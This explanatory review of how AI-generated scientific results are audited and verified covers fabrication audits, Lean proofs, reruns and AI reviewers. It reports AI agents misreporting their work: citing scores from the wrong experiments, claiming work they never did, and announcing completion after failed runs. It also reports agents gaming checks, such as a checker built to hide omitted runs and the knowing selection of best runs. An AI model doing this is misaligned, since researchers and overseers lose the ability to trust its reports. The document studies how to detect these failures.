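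The 21.2 percent figure is probably an underestimate. The researchers tried two coding agents on the same 30 papers and had experts check the agents' findings. They chose Claude Code because the experts confirmed 142 of its 144 findings. Codex raised more false alarms, but the experts confirmed 270 of its findings, so Claude Code must have missed many real mismatches.

The accepted conference papers' low fabrication rate in the table is also misleading, because it comes largely from missing code, which kept the agent from checking some claims. Of the claims it could check, 37 percent failed, compared with 64 percent for the rejected papers and 14 percent for The AI Scientist. The conference's AI reviewers had flagged only 142 of the 1,027 fabricated claims that FabScore found in these submissions.

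### Google's chain of evidence

Google researchers have tried to prevent these failures by changing how a system writes its papers. *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes a principle called Chain-of-Evidence, which requires every claim to link to a source, such as a line in an experiment log. The researchers' system attaches a source to each claim as it drafts the paper, then checks the claims against those sources before it finishes. Google announced the system as the Science One Framework in July 2026 (Meng and Pfister, 2026).

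They also audited 75 papers, 15 from each of five systems, on problems such as reducing the cost of moving data between cloud servers. All the systems used the same language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. They checked scores in only 12 papers per system, because scores on one task depended on the computer's speed.

| System | Scores that matched a rerun | Papers that broke the task's rules | References that did not exist | Methods that matched the code |
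|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

Some of the failures were clearly misleading. In one paper, The AI Scientist submitted code that scored 22.79 but reported 25.39, a score from a different experiment in which it had removed part of the method. Four of its seven mismatched scores came from mixing up experiments, though in one case the paper understated the result. AutoResearchClaw works in 23 stages. The agent that writes the paper has no access to the final program's logic, so it invents names and descriptions for methods that the code doesn't contain.

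Other failures were more ordinary. Some of AutoResearchClaw's programs crashed because helper files were missing, and its three "non-existent" references all cited one real paper under the wrong title. The comparison is also partly unfair to The AI Scientist. Its instructions assumed a machine-learning project, so Meng and colleagues had to rewrite many of them, and they advise against comparing The AI Scientist with the other systems on rule-breaking or on whether the methods a paper describes match its code.

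Google's researchers wrote the audit and also built ScientistOne, the system that scored best on it, which they designed to pass checks of this kind. Its result shows that a system can avoid these particular errors, but other errors may remain. ScientistOne's one failure on methods was a paper that described a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" guided by a language model, when the code was a fixed routing procedure that used no language model. Google's announcement gives this phrase as an example of the other systems' errors.

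A study can be weak even if its claims are traceable. An automated reviewer gave ScientistOne's papers an average of 4.5 out of 10 and would have accepted six of the 15. That was the best result of the five systems, but a common criticism in its reviews was that papers lacked comparisons with published methods.

### Do later systems make fewer errors?

Developers tend to see these failures as early problems. Jeff Clune, who helped create The AI Scientist, told Scientific American to expect "a lot of slop and garbage" in the very short term but thinks AI systems will eventually be far better at science than people. FabScore's results fit this view, since FARS is the newest system and has by far the fewest fabrications. But the systems worked on different problems, and the two 2025 sources did worse than the 2024 one. Chen and colleagues suggest that some of The AI Scientist's reliability came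 from the fixed data sets and code templates that people prepared for it.

A better test gives different models the same problems. In *Into the Unknown* (October 2026), Lee, Kim and colleagues asked scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, to propose 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers. Nine AI agents attempted each one, and 114 of the 135 resulting papers failed an integrity check. The most common faults were mismatches between paper and code, numbers that contradicted the records, and claims of work the agent had not done.

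Eleven of GPT-6 Astra's 15 papers passed, compared with six for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Four of Claude Opus 5.5's papers passed, while none from Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5 or the other four agents did. Only one of GPT-6 Astra's papers contained false claims of completed work, compared with 11 of Claude Opus 5's. Later models seem to make fewer of these errors, though even the best one had about a quarter of its papers fail.

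GPT-6 Astra was the judge in this study and could have favoured its own work. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) had a model from another company regrade 30 of the papers. That model ranked the agents, grouped by developer, in the same order but passed twice as many papers. The improvement is therefore probably real, but the exact pass rates depend heavily on the judge.

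Alfaqeeh and colleagues also traced 256 numbers from these papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported ones were in the agent's files but came from the wrong experiment, measure or run, like The AI Scientist's 25.39. Outright invention is therefore less common than the word "fabrication" suggests. The obvious automatic check, which only looks for a number somewhere in the files, would accept 87 to 95 percent of these misplaced ones.

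Some newer agents still select results after seeing them. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a 2026 study, InnovationEval, in which agents repeated nearly identical training runs, submitted the best result for each data set, and mentioned this only in passing or not at all. The agents' transcripts show that they knew they were doing this. Without the selection, most of the improvement they had claimed disappeared.

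### Are machines easier to audit than people?

Developers can also argue that a machine can record everything it does, which few human scientists do. Human papers are an imperfect standard. Tregoning (2026), in *Is the scientific paper still a fraud?*, argues that their formal structure makes research look planned and linear when it is really messy. Alfaqeeh and colleagues mention a program that recalculated about 250,000 statistical results in psychology papers and found at least one inconsistency in about half the papers.

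A large experiment from November 2026 supports the developers' argument. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes how 936 agents run by 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies in twelve weeks and published their code, data and messages. They also kept a ledger linking 1.92 million reported numbers to the files behind them. When agents recalculated headline findings from the saved files, they reproduced every claim they tested. An agent that edited a journal for the group read the code of three submissions and found a serious problem in each within 15 minutes. In one, a program overwrote failed attempts with the correct answer. Few human research groups could be audited so quickly. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reports that the agents produced rigorous research but still needed human guidance.

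However, agents don't always keep good records. Lee and colleagues told their agents exactly which files to submit, including a dated plan and a log of every training run, but 128 of the 135 submissions still had inadequate records. A log can also record a mistake as a success. Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments but left four out of the program that launched them. It then wrote a checker that used the launch program's list instead of the original plan, so the checker missed the omission and reported that all 41 runs were complete.

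People can also alter logs. Luo and colleagues edited some to match the flaws they had planted, and a dishonest researcher could do the same. A system's log also doesn't cover what people do outside the system. The AI Scientist's log could contain every experiment behind its accepted paper and still not show which other papers people decided not to submit.

### Too long to read

Even a complete and accurate log may be too long for anyone to read. In Lee and colleagues' study, half of the runs by the model Kimi K3 took more than 4,409 recorded steps. At one minute per step, a person would need 73 hours to read a run of that length, or about nine working days for one paper. At ten seconds each, checking the 1.92 million numbers in the 936 agents' ledger would take more than 5,000 hours.

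Other programs can do much of this reading. Lee and colleagues' AI judge took 63 hours to grade papers that had taken the agents 1,943 hours to produce. But an AI judge also makes mistakes, and somebody has to check for them. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore wrote a simpler checker that uses no language model and matches each number to a specific experiment. When it certified a number as traceable, human readers agreed in 78 of 85 cases. However, it certified only about a quarter of the numbers, and most of the rest were also traceable, so a person would still have many to check.

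Another approach is to make the record shorter and better organized. The system in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) saves its plans before running the experiments, then lists each claim with its evidence and notes whether the work was exploratory. It can add to these records but is not supposed to change earlier entries, and it stores a digital fingerprint of each file so that others can detect changes. One command regenerates every reported number, table and figure without using AI. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) describes a system that also records repairs and any requirements it failed to meet. With these records, a reviewer can go straight from a claim in the paper to the relevant part of the log.

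This works well for claims in the paper but not for results the paper omits. If a system ran 50 versions of a method and reported only the best, the score could be real, the code could reproduce it and the description could be accurate, so the paper could pass all four of Google's checks. To detect that selection, a reviewer needs a list of all 50 runs and their scores, which would fit on a page. The software that launches the runs should write the list, because an agent that leaves runs out of its paper could also leave them out of its own list.

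## Can people check what AI systems produce?

Reviewers can sometimes check a result directly, without a record of the search that produced it. How easy this is depends on the kind of claim. A computer can check a proof line by line, and an agent can often rerun a calculation within hours, but repeating an experiment takes as long as the cells take to grow or the powders to react.

### What a proof assistant settles

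Long before AI wrote proofs, mathematicians argued about proofs that people could not fully check. The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced it to a finite list of cases and had a computer work through them. People could follow the strategy but could not check every case by hand. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) recounts the long debate this started about whether such an argument counts as a proof. In 1979 Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis raised a similar doubt about formal proofs that computer programs are correct. They argued that mathematicians trust a theorem because many people read it, doubt it, simplify it and use it, and that nobody would do this with a long mechanical proof.

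Proof assistants addressed part of this objection. In Lean, a program called the kernel checks each proof. The kernel is small enough for people to audit, and once they trust it, they don't have to trust whoever wrote the proof. Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the four-colour theorem in 2005. Human reviewers had even more trouble with Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, referees worked on it for years and could not certify it. A formal version settled the matter in 2014.

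The software around the kernel can still let mistakes through. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a bug in older versions of Lean that made at least three proofs by the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 appear to pass without the normal kernel check. Lean's developers have fixed the bug, and the community has released a stricter checking program called Comparator. The bug is a good reason to run several independent checkers, as the Lean and Mathlib communities did for the Riemann hypothesis.

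### True statements about nothing

Lean's kernel confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the formal statement is the one people meant. For example, the claim that every even prime above 2 is a perfect square is true only because there are no even primes above 2. Lean would accept a proof of this claim, even though the proof would show nothing about squares.

The same thing can happen by accident. An early version of a problem in CombiBench, a set of mathematics problems for testing AI, involved the smallest period of a repeating sequence. The Lean code required that no smaller number, including zero, be a period. Every sequence matches itself when shifted by zero places, so no sequence could meet the condition, and a program could "prove" whatever the problem asked. Gusev and Bernal Neira mention a case from physics in which a theorem referred to a class of functions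 that turned out to contain only the zero function. Lean had accepted the theorem, but a human reviewer noticed the problem.

Lean's arithmetic also differs from ordinary arithmetic in places. For the counting numbers, Lean defines both 2 − 3 and 2/0 as 0. The equation n − 5 + 5 = n therefore fails when n is 3, because 3 − 5 gives 0 and adding 5 gives 5. A reader who doesn't know this can mistake a wrong statement for a correct one.

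Ammanamanchi and colleagues searched for such errors in five widely used benchmarks and their variants, which together contain about 10,000 problems. Their programs produced 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases, a computer could confirm an error, such as a false statement or impossible conditions. The counts include duplicates, because several variants copy the same problems, and many of the other warnings may be false alarms.

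Gusev and Bernal Neira cite two more audits of proofs from 2026. In one, which covered a group of research agents, 34 of 71 Lean tasks passed because of a shortcut hidden in a definition. The other rejected 19 of 44 compiled proofs because they used a placeholder that makes Lean accept a result without proof. The placeholder is easy to find because Lean can list every assumption a proof relies on. A bad definition doesn't appear in that list, so someone has to read the definition to find the problem.

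These rates shouldn't be applied to famous theorems, whose statements get far more scrutiny than a benchmark problem. But large automated searches have a selection problem. *OEIS Open* (2026) points out that a mistranslated conjecture is probably easier to resolve than a correctly translated one. Suppose 50 of 1,000 conjectures are mistranslated, and a system resolves half of those but only 5 percent of the rest. It will resolve about 25 mistranslated conjectures and 48 sound ones, so about a third of its apparent successes will be worthless. However, in an earlier study that *OEIS Open* describes, people reviewed all 44 conjectures that a system had resolved and found no translation errors.

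Even careful human projects can get a statement slightly wrong. Hales's team proved that the density of spheres inside a ball of radius r is at most π/√18 + c/r. They meant c to be a single constant for all arrangements of spheres, but a later reader noticed that their formal statement let it differ from one arrangement to another. The kernel could not have caught this mistake, which doesn't affect the main result because c/r shrinks to zero as the ball grows either way.

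### How much is left to read?

In August 2026 OpenAI released Lean proofs for ten open problems. People have to read much less than the size of the files suggests, because they need to read the statements rather than the proofs. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) reports 20.6 megabytes of proofs and 55.6 kilobytes of statements, a ratio of 379 to 1. One of the more complicated statements is 223 lines long.

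Reading those lines properly still takes expertise. The statement files contain 218 definitions that OpenAI's system wrote instead of taking them from Mathlib, the shared library that many mathematicians have checked. A reader has to compare each definition with the term's standard meaning. OpenAI's records list the whole collection as "agent-reviewed".

One of the ten results is a counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, which says that certain infinite groups can be recovered from an algebra built from them. Within a day, a critique appeared claiming that the groups in the counterexample lacked a property the conjecture requires. The critique looked machine-written, and commentators found an apparent error in it. Kallel and El Louadi describe the dispute as unresolved at the end of August and treat it as a case where a formal proof failed to settle the question.

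They report that the formal statement includes the disputed property and defines it in the standard way. Lean would have rejected the proof if the groups lacked that property, so this objection must be wrong. Someone could still object to another of the file's 22 local definitions, but would have to say which one.

Kallel and El Louadi also argue that no machine can ever check whether a formal statement matches its intended meaning. To check this by formal proof, someone would first have to write the intended meaning in formal language, and then the same question would arise about that version. This argument shows that a proof assistant can't do the check, but not that only people can, because a language model can also compare an ordinary description with the formal statement. Experiments are needed to find out whether models do this reliably. Gusev and Bernal Neira suggest rechecking a random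 sample of such comparisons, some made by people and some by agents, to see which group makes more mistakes.

### The proofs of autumn 2026

The largest AI proofs of the autumn left people with different kinds of work.

| Result | Announced | Lean code | What was left for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force | 8 September | About 230,000 lines | Deciding whether this is the problem that matters |
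| Riemann hypothesis | 20 November | About 17 million lines | Understanding why it is true |
| Navier–Stokes without an outside force | 20 November | About 600,000 lines | Checking a numerical part that was still unreleased in November |

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars to anyone who could determine whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that a quantity such as its speed becomes infinite in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that it can. About ten thousand agents worked on the proof for 88 hours, and translating it into the proof-checking language Lean took another 17.

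The proof uses a specially designed outside force to make the fluid blow up, which option C of the official problem allows. But most experts had been thinking of a fluid with no outside force, as Howlett (2026) reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago said, "The Clay problem is settled", but he thinks the main question about the equations is a different one. Diego Córdoba, whose earlier work the proof builds on, defends including a force because every real fluid is subject to one. However, three other mathematicians soon showed that OpenAI's method needs a force, and that the force has to be unlike anything in nature.

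So the statement-matching problem can arise without Lean. An eminent mathematician wrote the official wording in plain English, and it still allowed an answer to a question that most experts weren't asking.

Blow-up with the force has been proved. In November Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge posted a proof of blow-up without the force, which they had written with a lot of help from AI. When Liu described it later that month, they had released the Lean library but not the numerical part of the argument, so other people could not yet check the whole proof.

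The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026) announces no prize for either problem. The institute calls the proof of the Riemann hypothesis an event of "enormous historic significance" and expects the path to human understanding to be arduous. Its rules require both correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding", and a Lean certificate establishes only correctness. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis wanted a similar standard in 1979, though they were wrong if they meant that mechanical proofs can't be trusted. A proof nobody understands is still of limited use to someone who wants to extend it.

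### A certified theorem with an uncertain explanation

When an AI system releases a written proof together with Lean code, the code may be correct even if the written proof is not. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) demonstrate this in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave GPT-6 Astra a short but faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked for a Lean version of it. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 when x is 0, although the original expression equals 1 there. The model returned a correct Lean proof that used the right factors, (x + 1)(x − 1)². Anyone who saw only that the code compiled could have concluded that the written argument was also correct.

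Bastounis and colleagues found differences of this kind in OpenAI's proof with the outside force. For example, one estimate in the written version needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version needs five. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different method. They accept that Lean establishes the theorem and do not claim that the written proof is wrong, but they argue that people still have to referee it.

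They also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing. People can still compare a particular paper with its code, as they did, because the proof is about all possible texts taken together.

Most AI-written mathematics doesn't come with Lean code for every claim. In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, roughly half of them unverified, from about 4,000 attempted problems. Liu reports that within days OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.

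### Rerunning calculations

Human scientists' record of producing reproducible computational work sets a modest standard. In a study published in 2018, researchers requested the materials behind 204 randomly selected papers from *Science* and reproduced the results of 26 percent. In another study, one researcher tried to rebuild 255 machine-learning methods from the papers alone and succeeded with 63.5 percent. The two figures are not comparable because the fields differ and many of the failures in the *Science* study came from missing materials.

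Agents have become much better at running existing code. In CORE-Bench, an agent receives the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce specific results. On the hardest tasks, the best score rose from 21 percent in 2024 to 78 percent with a model from late 2025, and the benchmark's maintainers declared it solved.

AI agents have done worse when they had to write the code themselves. In early 2025, the best agent scored 27 percent on replicating a set of machine-learning papers, while human researchers scored 41 percent on the same set. In March 2026, none of the agents tested on PRBench could reproduce a physics paper from start to finish. Both results predate the current models, which have improved quickly on related work. On Terminal-Bench Science, a set of 70 tasks from real research, Gusev and Bernal Neira list scores of 10 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 65 percent for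 GPT-6 Astra, which was released in September 2026.

Agents can also check work that people would probably never have rerun, since each paper might take a person days. One system tried to rerun selected calculations from 111 published papers in computational physics and raised substantial concerns about roughly two fifths of them.

A failed check can look like a successful one, though. In a 2026 test on 97 scientific workflows, the best agents completed 20. Researchers examined failed runs from one set-up, which they had used with ten models. In three quarters of those runs, the agent still reported in its last message that the work was complete. Someone who relies on an agent to rerun a study therefore needs to look at the output files as well as the agent's report. Even a perfect rerun will repeat any mistake in the original code.

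### Experiments and the A-Lab

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) argues that agents have made ideas easy to produce, while tests remain slow and expensive. One of its examples is a search for existing drugs that might treat scarring of the liver. Gary Peltz of Stanford University picked two candidates from his own reading, and the company's system, Co-Scientist, picked three. Neither of Peltz's drugs helped in tests on living human liver cells, while two of Co-Scientist's did. Five drugs are too few to show that the system chooses better than an expert, and the company selected the example. But it does show why testing takes up the time, since nobody could have told the good candidates from the bad ones without it, and every additional suggestion would have needed another test.

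Robots can run some experiments, but people have to check the robots' conclusions. The best-known dispute over such conclusions concerns the A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, California. It mixes powders, heats them in furnaces, and identifies the products from how they scatter X-rays. In 2023 Nathan Szymanski, Gerbrand Ceder and colleagues reported in *Nature* that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days of continuous work. They had chosen the targets from computer predictions of stable materials and described the compounds as new.

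Leslie Schoop of Princeton University, Robert Palgrave of University College London and several colleagues checked the published X-ray analyses one by one. In 2024 they concluded that the laboratory had not discovered any new materials. They found that the software had often accepted poor matches between the measured X-ray pattern and the predicted structure.

Their other main objection is that the predictions gave every element its own fixed places in the crystal, but in real crystals, two similar elements often share the same places at random. The ordered and disordered versions of a material can have very similar X-ray patterns, and chemists already knew many of the disordered ones. The A-Lab could therefore have made a known material and recorded it as the new one it was looking for.

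Ceder acknowledged that a human expert could analyse the patterns better than the software, but defended the work as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory could do. Neither side conceded the main point. The critics have the stronger case on novelty, because anyone claiming to have made a new compound must show that it isn't a known one. But the team also set out to show that the robots could mix, heat and measure the powders properly, and the critics' objections don't show that they failed to do so.

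The weak step was the automatic judgement of success. The software that compared each product with its target served as the laboratory's scoring rule, and when it accepted a poor match, the laboratory moved on to the next compound. The critics could find these poor matches without repeating any syntheses because the team had published its X-ray patterns. Settling the hardest cases would take better measurements of the samples.

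Experiments run by human scientists often fail to replicate too. Large projects that repeated published experiments got the original result in 36 percent of cases in psychology and 61 percent in experimental economics. Those projects took years, so most experiments are never tested this way.

### A few weeks of work and months of review

AI agents can quickly create a review backlog. Gusev and Bernal Neira ran their agents on five areas of theory, including optimization and thermodynamics, and asked for experimental proposals in a sixth area. In a few weeks, using subscriptions that cost 800 dollars a month, the agents produced eight experimental programmes and enough material for 45 papers, 22 of which were already complete drafts.

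The researchers assumed that each of these 53 items would take three working days to check, or about 160 days in total, which is more than seven months for one person. This estimate seems low because the documents run to 1,699 pages. A reviewer would have to check nearly 11 pages of technical material a day and also find out whether each result was new. Gusev and Bernal Neira have found no major scientific error in the part they have checked, but they don't say how large that part is. They also haven't yet confirmed that the agents' Lean statements match the claims in the drafts.

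Screening many problems at once creates similar work. In a January 2026 study, a Google DeepMind system went through 700 problems marked as open on a list of Paul Erdős's questions.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems screened | 700 |
| Answers the system flagged as possible solutions | 212 |
| Answers that experts graded | 200 |
| Answers that were correct | 63 |
| Answers that were correct and meaningful | 13 |

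The other 50 correct answers interpreted the problem in a way Erdős had not intended, often one that made it trivial. This is the same statement-matching problem, though no Lean code was involved. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), five of the 13 meaningful answers seemed to be new, and for the other eight the system had found solutions that were already in the literature. Experts therefore graded about 15 answers for every meaningful one, and 40 for every seemingly new one.

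Thirteen out of 700 is not the system's success rate, since nobody graded the answers it didn't flag and some of the problems may have no reachable solution. The study is also weak evidence about current systems, because later in 2026 AI systems proved results far harder than most of these problems. But experts may still have as much to read if a better model attempts more problems.

Some teams already leave much of their systems' output unread. Gusev and Bernal Neira mention a system that took about 6,500 problems from published papers and selected 77 results by automatic grading. Experts reviewed only 15 of those, and one later turned out to be already known. ScientistTwo, another Google system, produced 86 papers, and people read 33 of them.

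### How many errors do human reviewers find?

Peer review is a less reliable filter than people usually assume. In controlled trials, mostly in medicine, researchers have inserted errors into a manuscript and sent it to reviewers. The reviewers found between a quarter and a third of the errors, and training made little difference. Reviewers might do better on a paper in their own specialty, or worse on a long proof, but no comparable trial has measured this for mathematics.

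More reviewers help, as long as they don't all miss the same errors. If each reviewer has a 70 percent chance of missing an error and their mistakes are independent, three reviewers all miss it 34 percent of the time (0.7³), and nine all miss it 4 percent of the time (0.7⁹). Anyone can run nine AI reviewers, though no journal could find nine human experts for every paper.

Whether that would work depends on how similar their mistakes are. For *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine language models from seven developers 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. The right answer was whichever one most of 100 people had chosen. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. A standard formula turns this into a number of independent votes:

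9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

The panel of nine was therefore equivalent to about two independent judges. Adding more models would barely help, since the formula never rises above 1/0.391, or about 2.6 votes. The panel got 72.0 percent of the questions right, and the best single model got 71.8 percent. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case.

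The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the questions are very different from a scientific paper. Kohli also chose many questions on which people disagree, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings that most of the 100 people did not choose. But a test on a different task, choosing the better of two answers, gave a similar figure of 2.0. In September 2026, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reported that a panel of ten other models was worth about 3.5 independent judges. Using models from different developers did not remove the shared errors.

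### Can AI reviewers close the gap?

AI reviewers can improve on the present system if they find more errors than human reviewers, who miss most of them. They can also work at any hour and in any quantity. In Gusev and Bernal Neira's experiment, agents found every error the researchers know about before a person had looked at the work. One agent wrote a program to certify solutions to optimization problems and reported that it worked for 269 of 289 problems. Another agent later noticed that the program accepted some invalid steps. The agents withdrew the claim and repaired the program, which then certified 203 problems. But nobody searched the same material independently, so all the agents could have missed other errors.

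Liu describes stronger evidence from OSVerify, a system in which one agent looks for possible errors in a proof and another tests whether they are real. It found mistakes in 11 of OpenAI's preprints that OpenAI's own model had missed. In another case, three leading systems, including one running GPT-6 Astra, reviewed a number-theory paper over 12 rounds without finding an error. OSVerify, running the older GPT-5.6 Sol, then found one.

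Liu works with the people who built OSVerify. The 11 preprints, out of 722 manuscripts, may not be a random sample, so we can't use them to estimate how common such mistakes are. The mistakes could range from a fatal gap to a slip that takes a minute to fix. Still, OSVerify used OpenAI's models to find errors in work by an OpenAI model. So models from the same developer don't necessarily share blind spots, and a better procedure can find errors that the same kind of model misses when simply asked to review a paper.

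However, several studies show that models tend to rate their own output too favourably, and that hidden text in a submission can manipulate them. Early tests on real scientific errors were also discouraging. SPOT, a benchmark from May 2025, contains 83 published papers with 91 errors that led to a correction or retraction. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o3, found 21 percent of these errors, and only 6 percent of its reports matched an error on the list. Some of the unmatched reports may have identified real errors that nobody had noticed, but a reviewer would still have had to read more than a dozen reports for each known error. Models have improved greatly since then, so these results are weaker evidence about AI review today.

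The kind of checking matters more than the number of AI reviewers. A proof assistant, a rerun of the code or an experiment can catch errors that every model on a panel would accept, because its result doesn't depend on how language models reason. Shared errors are most dangerous where reviewers have to rely on reading and judgement, such as when deciding whether a Lean definition means what it should or whether a result is new. Judging by the tests of The AI Scientist and Agent Laboratory, one AI reviewer with the trace logs is probably more useful than several that see only the finished paper.

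Gusev and Bernal Neira propose measuring how good AI review is by having experts check a random sample of the claims that AI reviewers had accepted. The experts would publish the error rate and repeat the exercise for each new model. The sample size hardly depends on the number of claims. If experts check 300 random claims and find no errors, they can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 in 100 are wrong, whether the agents produced 10,000 claims or a million. A small team could check that many, but a low average error rate wouldn't be enough for a single claim on which someone's safety depended.

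This calculation assumes that the experts find every error in their sample, and the trials of peer review suggest that they won't. If they find only 30 percent of the errors, an audit that finds three bad claims in 100 implies that about ten are bad. The organizers can correct for this by planting known errors in the sample and counting how many the experts find.

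## What should be done with claims that no one can reproduce?

Outsiders cannot repeat the work behind many of the most important AI results of 2026. Some companies have not released the model they used, and some runs would cost millions of dollars to repeat. In other cases nobody recorded the search, officials are keeping the result secret, or only another AI can follow the argument. The right response to each obstacle depends on whether it also stops people from checking the result.

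### Five obstacles to repeating the work

| Obstacle | Another way to check the result | What the developer should disclose | What others can do with it meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased model | Check the proof, data or prediction directly | Prompts, computing time, number of failed attempts | Use whatever passes the check |
| Cost of the run | Check the finished result, or rerun a small part | Cost and method, with the model and prompts kept for later | Use whatever passes the check |
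| No record of the search | Check a proof, or test a pattern on new data | That nobody knows the number of attempts | Treat an untested pattern as an idea to test |
| Secrecy for security | Give outside experts confidential access | Who checked it, what they concluded, when it will appear | Take precautions that make sense anyway |
| An argument only AI can follow | Use a proof assistant or an experiment | A formal statement that people can read | Use the conclusion, but not yet extend the method |

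An unreleased model is often the least serious of these obstacles. In August 2026, three months before the Riemann hypothesis was fully proved, an Anthropic employee with no mathematical training asked an unreleased version of Claude to try to prove it. The hypothesis is that certain points, called zeros, all lie on one line. Mathematicians had proved this for about 42 percent of them, and the model raised the figure to more than 66 percent. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that people then condensed the argument and checked it in Lean, and that a later proof by a different method gave the same figure. Outsiders still couldn't run the model, but the Lean check and the second proof each gave them good reason to believe the theorem.

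High cost doesn't have to prevent checking either. OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations took about 130 billion tokens of output. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite an outside estimate that such a run would cost a customer between several million and about ten million dollars, though it may have cost OpenAI only about one million. Checking the finished proof costs much less. Computing prices also tend to fall, so a rerun may become affordable in a few years if the company keeps the model and the prompts.

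If nobody recorded a search, the harm depends on what the search produced. A missing record would not weaken a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but it does weaken a correlation found in a large data set, because nobody can find out afterwards how many attempts it took. Someone therefore has to test the correlation on new data.

When only another AI can follow an argument, a formal proof still lets people rely on the conclusion, though they can't easily extend the method. Without a formal proof or an experiment, the only evidence is agreement among AI reviewers, so the claim should count as a conjecture.

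All these checks apply to what a system found, but not to how it found it. In 2024 the microbiologist José Penadés described a problem to Google's Co-Scientist. Within two days its top-ranked answer was the hypothesis that his team had spent most of a decade working to prove and had not published. According to Google DeepMind, he emailed the company to ask whether his computer had been compromised, and the company told him it had not. His laboratory's experiments support the hypothesis, but the public has mainly Google's word that the system reached it independently.

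There is a similar dispute about Navier–Stokes. Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI started its run after hearing of his progress on the problem. OpenAI says its investigation ruled out any influence from prompts he typed into Codex, its coding agent. Like the dispute over whether Claude could have learned of the ART repeats from a biologist's drafts, this one depends on records that only the company involved holds.

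### Anthropic's attack on lattice cryptography

Anthropic's results on lattice cryptography came from an internal model, yet outside experts assessed them within weeks. Lattice cryptography is a leading replacement for current encryption methods that a large quantum computer could break. In a typical scheme, the secret is a list of numbers, and the public key contains many equations in those numbers, each with a small error added. Ordinary algebra would reveal the secret if the equations were exact, but nobody knows a fast way to find it when they contain errors. Structured schemes generate many equations from a few numbers, which makes keys smaller but creates patterns that an attacker might exploit. ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two standards from the US agency NIST, are structured schemes.

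On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers. One describes a quantum attack on some structured lattice problems, and the other three support the security of certain lattice systems. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that the proofs are machine-checked in Lean. Two weeks before publication, Anthropic had shared the results with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers. The group published its verdict the same day the papers came out.

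CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that the computation the attack needs grows roughly as n^(log n), where n is the size of each structured component and the number of components stays fixed. If we use base-2 logarithms and ignore all constants, doubling n from 256 to 512 raises this from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹. Growth of 2ⁿ would raise it from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹², so the attack is a major theoretical advance.

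The attack is also useless in practice, because the constants are enormous. CIRG estimates that it would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against even the smallest versions of the two standards. The observable universe contains about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. The standards also keep n at 256 and add components for higher security, so the slow growth with n doesn't apply to them directly.

No one had to rerun Claude to evaluate the attack. Lean can check the theorem about it, but people had to work out whether a bank should worry about the attack. The panel used AI models to help optimize the attack and estimate its cost. NIST said on 3 December that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised organizations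 to keep to their existing timetables.

One of Anthropic's claims is much harder to assess. The company said it had found no better way to attack unstructured lattices, or to attack any mainstream lattice system without a quantum computer. CIRG counts the findings on unstructured lattices, together with the new proofs in their favour, as meaningful evidence that those systems are secure. Anyone can check the proofs, but a failed search is informative only if the searcher tried hard, and outsiders can't run the model to find out what it would miss. The panel therefore asks AI companies to share what they tried, which systems resisted attack and how much effort they spent on each.

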